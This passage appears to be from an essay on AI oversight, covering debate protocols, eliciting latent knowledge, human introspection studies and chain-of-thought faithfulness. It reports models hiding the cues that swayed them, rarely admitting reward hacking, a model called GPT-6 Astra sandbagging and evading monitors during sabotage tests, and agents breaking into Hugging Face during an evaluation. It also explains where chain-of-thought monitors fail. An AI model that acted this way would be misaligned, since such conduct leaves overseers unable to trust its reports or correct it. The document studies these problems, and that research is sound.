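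A dishonest prover might split a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, without either side being able to tell which. The estimator can then answer that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which implies that the original claim is false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim and correctly say that 90% is too low, but its reward is small because the estimator was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to about one point.

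Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from profiting on average, even when neither can find the flaw. An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ.

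Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten subclaims is false has ρ = 10. The number of debates needed to train the systems grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Six rounds with ten subclaims each produce a million final steps. To get a useful signal, training needs on the order of 4,000 debates if ρ = 4 and a million if ρ = 10, at which point debate takes as much work as checking every step.

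The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments, because it can't distinguish a delicate true argument from an obfuscated false one. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, since one bad step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those in Lean instead. The first version of their main theorem also had an error in the definition of stability, which three of them found and corrected. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a follow-up from October 2026, uses a related measure of how sensitive a conclusion is to its subclaims. Its condition allows a protocol to sample some subclaims more often than others.

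The proof has two limitations. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the method is practical only if each round has very few. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction uses the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator another way. The result still narrows the obfuscated arguments problem. Overseers have some hope of checking conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, as in much of empirical science, and less hope with those that depend on a long chain of reasoning.

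### What a system knows and what a human would believe

Debate rewards a system for persuading a judge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to make a system report what it has already worked out, even when no judge could tell whether the report is true.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The footage would look perfect, but to predict it correctly the predictor has to take the screen into account, so the information that the diamond is gone is presumably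 somewhere inside the predictor.

The natural remedy is to train an additional part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can mark its answers only in cases they understand. They would have to train it on those and hope that it stays accurate in the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get full marks:

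- The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

When the thief uses the screen, the translator answers that the diamond has gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. Training on cases that people can mark correctly doesn't favour either one, because both give the same answers in those cases. If people mark some cases wrongly, training favours the simulator, because it repeats their mistakes. Unlimited questioning doesn't help, since the simulator would give a believable answer to every question.

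Christiano and colleagues went through a series of remedies and found a way for each to fail. One was to have AI assistants teach people more about the vault, so that they could label harder cases. But training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one to explain it, and people's understanding would then lag behind the predictor's. For instance, a future program might predict how a protein folds using a fraction of the compute needed by one that could also explain why.

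Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that the honest translator is simpler than the human simulator. But the translator may have to become more complex as the predictor becomes more capable, while the simulator only has to model a human, whose complexity is fixed. The translator could therefore end up more complicated than the simulator.

Overseers could also compare answers across nearly identical cases. If the camera tampering is obvious in one case and hidden in another, a simulator will report it only in the first, and the mismatch will expose the simulator. This is one of the better ideas, and it uses the overseers' ability to rerun a system on altered inputs. But a reporter might learn to keep its false answers consistent.

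These failures are only possibilities. Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy as soon as they can describe one plausible system that would defeat it, and they wrote that many promising approaches remained unexplored. The example is still troubling because anyone can understand what it means for a diamond to be missing. The difficulty comes from rewarding answers that people approve of, not from alien concepts or long explanations. A human expert whose clients can't check her work faces a similar temptation to tell them what they will approve of.

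### Whether time is the only limit

All these methods can leave an overseer with justified beliefs that she doesn't understand. Two thinkers disagree about whether she could always come to understand those beliefs given enough time.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be explained. He compares them to universal computers. An old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. In the same way, he argues, a superhuman AI might think faster and remember more than a person, but it couldn't have ideas that people could never understand, because people can use tools to make up the difference in speed and memory.

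The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that some truths are closed to the human mind. He argued in 1989 that each kind of mind can form only certain concepts, so a monkey may be unable to grasp something a person can. His main example of a truth closed to us is how the brain produces consciousness. More time or data wouldn't help with such a problem, because the obstacle is how our minds work.

Deutsch's comparison with computers doesn't settle the matter, because a patient person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model without understanding what the model was doing. Deutsch can reply that understanding is something a brain computes, so a person with enough time and memory could compute that too. But this assumes that people can learn any way of thinking, which McGinn denies. McGinn's comparison with monkeys isn't conclusive either, because monkeys have no writing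 or mathematics, which people have used to acquire concepts their ancestors lacked.

If Deutsch is right, an overseer could follow an explanation of an AI system's plan, though it might take her ten years of study, whereas on McGinn's view there may be no explanation she could follow. If she has only ten hours to approve or reject the plan, she won't understand it in either case, and she can't tell from this which of them is right.

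The views do differ on how she should use additional time. On Deutsch's view, it makes sense to study in advance, divide the work among colleagues and reuse what they learn. Christiano and colleagues offer some encouragement with a thought experiment in which aliens hand us the code of a simulation we live in. Working out its rules from scratch might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but matching the finished code to familiar things might take only a few years. Their point about the resources needed for explanation is less encouraging. If networks need fewer resources to acquire knowledge than people need to absorb it, an overseer with a fixed budget will fall further behind, even if she could in principle understand all of it.

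On McGinn's view, the questioner wastes her time studying any subject that is closed to her, and she should spend it checking the answerer's claims instead. Twenty rounds of the graph protocol take just as long whether or not she could ever understand why the graphs differ. But she has to understand the claim she is checking, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, so she can't ask about anything for which she could never have a concept.

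## How well human experts report what they know

Questions reveal only what the answerer can report. The fair comparison for an AI system is a human expert, not someone with perfect self-knowledge. Psychologists have checked people's accounts of their own thinking since at least the 1930s. They have mostly used volunteers and simple tasks, because an experimenter can judge a report's accuracy only if she knows what caused the behaviour.

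### Causes that people miss

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people didn't think of this until Maier casually set a cord in motion. They then usually found the answer within 45 seconds. When Maier asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

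In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson collected results like this and added several experiments. In one experiment, 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

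Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people in these experiments consider what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, without looking inward. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave participants a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details between versions of the file, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, to measure how much each detail changed participants' ratings of her. The participants then said how much they thought each detail had influenced them. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how each detail would influence a person. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

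| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports and the true effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants reported accurately what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders did just as well (0.98). For the other three ratings, the participants' reports were nearly worthless, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Both groups seem to have relied on common beliefs about what affects what. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a strict test: a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The test matters for AI systems too, because a report is introspective only if it depends causally on the internal states it describes, and a correct report doesn't show this if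 an outsider could have guessed it.

The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes behind it. On this view, a shopper might report correctly that she compared each pair with the one before, without knowing that the order had biased the comparison. This may defend introspection philosophically, but it doesn't help an overseer much, since she most needs to know about the bias.

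### Reporting while the work is going on

Herbert Simon, who had disagreed with Polanyi about discovery, also disagreed with Nisbett and Wilson. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that the participants went wrong because they had to guess about things they had never attended to. People can reliably report what they are attending to at the moment, because it is in short-term memory, but another task can make them forget it within seconds. The best method is therefore to have people think aloud while they work, and the next best is to ask about a particular attempt just after it ends. A general question at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", encourages people to theorize about what they did instead of recalling it.

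Ericsson and Simon also noticed that every participant in Maier's study who described reaching the solution in more than one step remembered the hint. Those who didn't remember it said the solution had come to them all at once. Most people had overlooked this difference. An experiment from 1937 suggests that even insights that seem sudden may be reached in steps. People thinking aloud while solving block puzzles sometimes reported that the answer had come suddenly, but the records of what they had said always contained the steps leading up to it.

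Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports is weaker for experts, because the practice that makes people experts also makes their reports less complete. They hold that a process becomes automatic with enough repetition, after which little of it passes through short-term memory and people report it less fully. In one experiment, people learned pairs of syllables by linking them through an item they had met earlier. Most mentioned such a link when asked, but a group that practised for ten more rounds mentioned links less often. Chess grandmasters who think aloud tend to leave out whatever leads them straight to a good move.

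Ericsson and Simon describe a way to measure how much a report leaves out. People learned a category from examples, wrote down their rule for it in about eight words, and sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the items again using only the written rule, and strangers sorted them using the same rule. People's second sorting was closer to the strangers' than to their own first one, so they must have originally used something they hadn't written down. But all the sortings agreed closely, so about eight words captured most of what these people knew. These were simple laboratory categories, and a surgeon's knowledge may not condense so well.

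### Reasons for a choice that never happened

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested people's reports of their reasons by changing the outcome of a choice. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face in each. Six times, the experimenter showed them their choice again and asked for their reasons. Three of those times, he had secretly switched the photographs. Most participants didn't notice and explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

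The reasons people gave on those trials can't be true process explanations, because they never made the choice they were explaining. People could have produced those reasons from plausible beliefs about attractiveness. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), by the same group, presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers cited but nobody was following up with a programme of experiments. But choice blindness doesn't show that people's reasons are false when nobody has tricked them. Picking a face also has no serious consequences, and a surgeon would presumably notice if someone handed her the notes for an operation she had decided against.

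*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) found much more accurate reports. Participants chose between options with several attributes, as someone choosing a flat might weigh rent against size, and then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the paper's studies. Between a third and a half of participants also identified exactly which method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists who tried to predict the results expected people to know much less about their own weights.

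These results are compatible with the older ones. Someone who compares flats by rent and size attends to both, whereas the shoppers had no reason to attend to the order of the stockings. People seem to report fairly well on factors they considered deliberately and badly on influences they didn't notice. Much of an expert's skill may depend on influences the expert doesn't notice.

### What specialists say and what they do

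Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers often make judgements from lists of figures, so researchers can check their reports of how they used those figures. A psychologist diagnoses a series of patients from their scores on a personality test, or a broker rates a series of stocks by growth prospects and earnings. Each then states how much weight he gave each figure, and researchers fit an equation that predicts his judgements from the figures. If a broker says that growth and earnings count equally, but his ratings hardly change with growth, the equation will give growth a small weight, which shows that his report was wrong.

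Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and concluded that the specialists had little insight into themselves. Every study that compared stated and fitted weights found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson, who discuss this review, were more impressed that almost all the studies found at least some match, but they didn't attribute it to introspection. Clinicians learn during training that a high score on the schizophrenia scale suggests severe illness, so they could state that weight before seeing a patient. Similarly, a broker's guess about his neighbour's weights might match the broker's own fitted weights as well as his report about himself does. Some of the discrepancies may also come from the equations. If stocks with good growth prospects usually have good earnings too, several sets of weights will fit the ratings about equally well.

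If Nisbett and Wilson are right, specialists report best on the part of their skill they learned from textbooks, which an overseer could have learned without asking them.

Experts also leave out much of what they do when they explain it. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, an article about training staff to revive newborn babies, medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically omit an estimated 70% of the analytical and critical decisions it requires. Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview methods for recovering what they omit. The interviewer breaks the procedure into small pieces and presses the expert on the knowledge each piece requires. Surgical experts who taught with such prompts described 22% more steps on average than those who taught without them. A meta-analysis of teaching based on these methods found a benefit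 of 0.87 standard deviations. If test scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught this way would score higher than about four-fifths of those taught in other ways.

The 70% figure measures how many decisions medical experts leave out of their descriptions, so it doesn't show that 70% of their skill is impossible to put into words. To count the omissions, researchers need a fuller list, which somebody must have been able to write. Some of the omitted decisions may be like the position of the capacitor in Collins's laser, which builders could describe once someone realised that it mattered. The count excludes any decision that no expert can describe and no observer can detect.

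Builders of expert systems struggled with such omissions in the 1980s. They interviewed specialists and turned the answers into rules, which took a lot of work. The rules could be no better than what the specialists managed to say, and they might be out of date by the time they were finished. Researchers call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Machine learning gets around it by training a network on examples of good decisions, so no one has to state the rule, but the rule is then left unstated in the network's weights.

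### Letting a language model explain the experts

Language models might help by putting examples of expert behaviour into words. The tutoring experiments in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* compare a model's guide to good tutoring with the experts' own. The experts' guide came from an earlier cognitive task analysis of how four expert mathematics tutors respond to children's mistakes. It has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. OpenAI's GPT-4o read 320 short conversations, each with a child's mistake, a novice's reply and an expert's reply, and then wrote an eight-step guide to how the experts think.

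The researchers divided 456 people who had never tutored mathematics into five groups. Four groups read a guide, the fifth got no guidance, and everyone replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how many points higher, on average, an expert's reply scored than a novice's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance the novices read | Expert's lead over the novice (points) |
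|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| A guide by GPT-4o, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| A guide by GPT-4o, based on the conversations but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| A guide by GPT-4o, based on the conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

The guide with no limit on steps beat the experts' guide by about half a point, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the same kind of guide beat the experts' guide by about a quarter of a point.

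The table also suggests a more ordinary explanation than the recovery of tacit knowledge. When GPT-4o had to fit what it learned from the conversations into three steps, the same number as in the experts' guide, its advantage disappeared. The experts' guide lists many options for each step, which a beginner may find hard to use, while the second step of GPT-4o's longer guide is to start by acknowledging the child's effort. Around 60% of the replies from novices who read the longer guide began with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try". Their replies were more caring than those from novices who read the experts' guide, but the difference in usefulness was too small to be reliable.

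Surprisingly, GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with general tips on correcting students, taken from a college website and a university website, as with the guide based on the conversations. But its replies were less useful with the tips, so the conversations do seem to have added something specific to teaching mathematics. Eight experienced tutors who rated a sample of replies mostly agreed with GPT-4o's overall scores (a correlation of 0.71) but agreed less about usefulness (0.54). Nobody tested whether children learned more from the better replies. The result also depends on the model, since Claude 3 Haiku, which is older and weaker, wrote guides that did worse than the experts' own.

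The title claims more than the experiments can support. They test whether a guide helps someone write good replies, not whether it matches how an expert thinks. So a model can apparently write more useful advice than four experts gave in interviews, but that advice may still be a poor explanation of the process behind their skill.

### The dispute over a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue from evidence of this kind that people expect too much of machines. They want programs to justify decisions in the way that people do, with reasons that refer to beliefs and goals, and not by describing the program's "architectural innards". The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets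 out their argument:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand this.

The experiments support only half of the first premise. They show that people often give false reasons and that experts leave out a lot, but the premise compares people with AI, and none of the experiments measured how accurately an AI system explains itself. We can't tell from them whether a program would do better or worse than the shoppers who missed the effect of position. The studies of weighted choices also suggest that humans are more transparent than the argument assumes.

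Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects the premise on different grounds, arguing that people who give reasons also commit themselves to acting on them. Suppose a recruiter says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience, and then hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent. To avoid this, she has to make experience count from now on. So even if experience had nothing to do with her first decision, her explanation can become an accurate account of how she makes later ones.

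Later choice-blindness experiments partly support Peters. People who had defended a face they hadn't picked tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In another study, experimenters led people to believe they had taken the opposite position on a policy. Their attitudes changed, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the position. But reasons may not be necessary for such changes. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it by the wrong movement, and that this mistake also changed their later preferences. Perhaps people simply adjust their preferences to match what they believe they chose.

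Peters's example of a program is a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. It relies on ethnicity, but a separate tool explains its predictions by age, because the two are correlated in the records. The tool has no effect on the system, so the explanation stays false until a programmer corrects it. A human official who cited age would feel some pressure to start using it, but she could also go on relying on ethnicity, and the same correlation would make that hard for her colleagues to notice. Complaints about inconsistency are rare, which Peters takes as a sign that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. They could equally be rare because inconsistency is hard to see, as with the essay marker whose verdicts each look sensible alone.

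Peters's contrast is also weaker for language models than for the tools he has in mind. A language model can write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, which becomes part of the input for its answer. This text can therefore influence the decision, although it sometimes leaves out the real cause. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than programs, and in 2022 he knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

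Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but disputes the second. He thinks people can tolerate opacity in one another because human minds are stable, similar and fairly safe. Even a person who explains herself poorly won't decide to turn the universe into paper clips, the sort of goal some writers fear an AI system might pursue. He also worries, less dramatically, that programs could invent forms of discrimination that nobody knows to look for. He adds that we shouldn't trust opaque humans either if new kinds kept appearing with different goals and as little concern for our welfare.

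Experiments on helping behaviour partly support Hill. John Darley and Bibb Latané found in many settings that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Participants insisted that the others had made no difference, and people who only read about the experiments also predicted no effect. So human minds aren't as predictable to other humans as Hill suggests. But because people share this tendency, psychologists who have measured it in one group can warn another about it. An overseer has less reason to assume that what she learned about one AI system holds for the next, because the two may differ in training data and design.

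The second premise also fails when a program has a technical fault. If a network recognises horses by a watermark, reasons that refer to beliefs and goals won't reveal this, so someone has to look at how the program works or test it. Such tests are often easy to run, because an overseer can rerun a program on altered inputs, which she can't do with a judge. Even if the program's explanations are no worse than the judge's, she has good reason to ask for the tests as well.

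## How well AI systems report what they do

Norman Maier could test each participant with the moving cord only once, because afterwards the person knew the solution. Researchers can ask a language model the same question twice, first without a hint and then with one, because the model keeps no memory of the first attempt. If its answer changes, they can check whether the hint appears in its chain of thought.

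### The hint test

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. In a new conversation, the experimenter asks the same question but adds a cue that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, the experimenter assumes the cue influenced it.
4. The experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models were swayed by cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, but never mentioned those cues in their explanations. AI companies have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. These models write a long chain of thought and are rewarded if their final answer is right, so the chain of thought should help them reach that answer.

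Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. More reinforcement learning improved the rates modestly and then stopped helping. When this training taught a model to exploit flaws in the scoring (reward hacking), the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

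Young repeated the test on twelve newer or updated models whose weights anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and another language model judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

| What the hint told the model | Changed answers in which the chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
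| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label on the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scoring method certainly matters, since a second method, which accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present his opinion as the reason for their answer.

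People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its chains of thought but none of its answers.

Written hints are also easier to notice than most influences. Young's sixth hint, which was closer to the stockings experiment, added no text but moved the suggested answer to the top of the list. Young left it out of the comparison because it changed only 186 answers. So we can't tell from these rates whether language models are better than shoppers at noticing the effect of position.

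*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested cues that are harder to notice. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. Some versions state the user's politics outright, while others leave the model to infer them from emails or browsing history. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a program that fetches the user's email. The researchers counted only chains of thought that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

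All 15 models stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it came through a tool rather than a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. AI agents get much of their information from tools, so the usual hint test may overstate how candid they are in practice.

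### What a missing hint proves

The test has two weaknesses. One is that a model may give the suggested answer for a reason other than the hint, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) warns. A model that wavers between two answers might have switched anyway, in which case an explanation that omits the hint would be accurate. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating the question without the hint. Gema and colleagues counted a response only if the same model had stayed uncommitted on the same scenario without the cue.

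The other weakness is that an explanation can leave out a cause without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test wrongly counts every omission as unfaithful, as if a model's computation could be written out completely as a series of steps. This is a fair objection to calling a model 30% unfaithful because it left out 30% of the hints. But the experimenter picks a hint because it changed the answer, so the hint isn't a minor detail. An overseer who wants to know whether a model was just agreeing with a professor needs the explanation to mention the professor, however accurate the rest of it is.

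Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models give the same answer to opposite questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Each argument could look fine on its own. Reasoning models did better than others on this test but still weren't entirely faithful.

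### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model doesn't need to mention a hint it can use without writing anything, but some tasks are too hard to do without writing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain why this is true of transformers, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of layers in order. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it out as text and then reads it. The model therefore has to use its chain of thought for any series of steps too long for the stack, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

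This argument shows that the text must contain some of the reasoning, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do, because they first learned language from human writing. They also distinguish a model's *need* to write out its reasoning from its *propensity* to do so when it doesn't have to. Overseers can rely less on propensity, because training may remove it. For instance, if developers penalise a model for writing about bad behaviour, it may learn to stop mentioning the behaviour while behaving just as badly.

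In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the argument by giving models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decode. One was an email containing a puzzle about a donkey that eats three inches of a piece of pasta and leaves eight. The model had to add four to the pasta's original length to get the answer, 15. If a model gave the right answer, it had almost certainly used the clue.

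METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought. In only three did a model plausibly omit both its main steps and any mention of the clue. Models did much better than in the usual hint test, but METR also used a looser definition of faithfulness. A model that worked through the clue's arithmetic but claimed to have seen it in a dream would pass. Under a stricter definition that required models to admit using the clue, they often failed even on hard clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt, because the models otherwise mostly ignored the clues.

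For many safety purposes, an overseer needs to know only whether a model used a clue, not whether it disclosed it. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the chains of thought and judge whether a clue had been used. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. But if only one run in a thousand used a clue, o3 would wrongly flag about 38 runs for each one it flagged correctly. Overseers would then need a further check to tell them apart.

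Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its written chain of thought. They took problems the model had solved correctly, put an error into one step of the chain, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

| Type of problem | Model's usual accuracy | Continuations that reached a wrong answer |
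|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics problems had different kinds of errors from the others, but further tests showed that task difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. When the error was a changed number, the rate rose from 3.9% on school mathematics to 64.5% on harder arithmetic.

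This fits the argument that models depend more on their text when a task is hard for them. Jia and Mu also conclude that on easy tasks the text carries no signal because the model ignores it, but their experiment doesn't show this. A student who corrects a wrong figure in her notes also gets the right answer, and her original notes may have accurately recorded her method. Jia and Mu acknowledge that they tested whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it matches the computation inside the model. The three models they tested were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

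### GPT-6 Astra

Overseers can rely on a model writing down its reasoning only as long as it can't do the task without writing. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its chain of thought could less reliably detect a particular behaviour, such as cheating. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

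Some of OpenAI's findings are reassuring. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which people told Astra to evade. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. But a model that is better at avoiding monitors would also be flagged less often. Astra may well misbehave less, since OpenAI reports improvements on other alignment tests too, though the flag count alone can't establish that.

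The limit on evasion may also be weaker than it sounds. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that the set of tasks Astra can do with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded". One possible reason is Astra's design, which Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes as a looped transformer, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. A looped transformer sends its internal activity through the same layers several times before writing a word. Such a design would let a model carry out a longer series of steps without writing any of them down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

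Other companies report similar trouble. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its chain of thought was still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman point out that these statements rest largely on the companies' own tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. The companies also measure monitorability in different ways, so nobody can reliably rank their models on it.

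Chains of thought remain valuable for now. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them, but it wasn't running at the time.

### Asking a model to look inward

A model could also describe its internal states without first writing anything about them. To find out whether such reports are introspective, researchers have used Nisbett and Wilson's test, which compares the reports with an outsider's guesses.

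In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate, but only on fairly simple tasks. In 2025, Song and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in models' answers to questions about grammar and found none. A model's statements matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

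Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options, such as two flats or two loans, using randomly chosen weights for each attribute, without telling them the weights. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, and training on accurate reports improved them further. This resembles the study in which people reported how heavily they had weighed rent against size, except that here the experimenters had set the weights. Neither the people nor the models had to describe anything as complicated as an expert's whole skill.

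Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a more direct method: put something into a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did this in four steps:

1. Record the model's activity when someone asks it about a word, such as "dust".
2. Subtract its average activity for other words, which leaves a pattern that stands for dust.
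3. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
4. On some trials, add the dust pattern to its activity while it answers.

A trial counts as a success only if the model reports detecting a thought before it mentions dust, and then identifies the thought correctly. Otherwise, the model might have inferred the thought from its own repeated mentions of dust.

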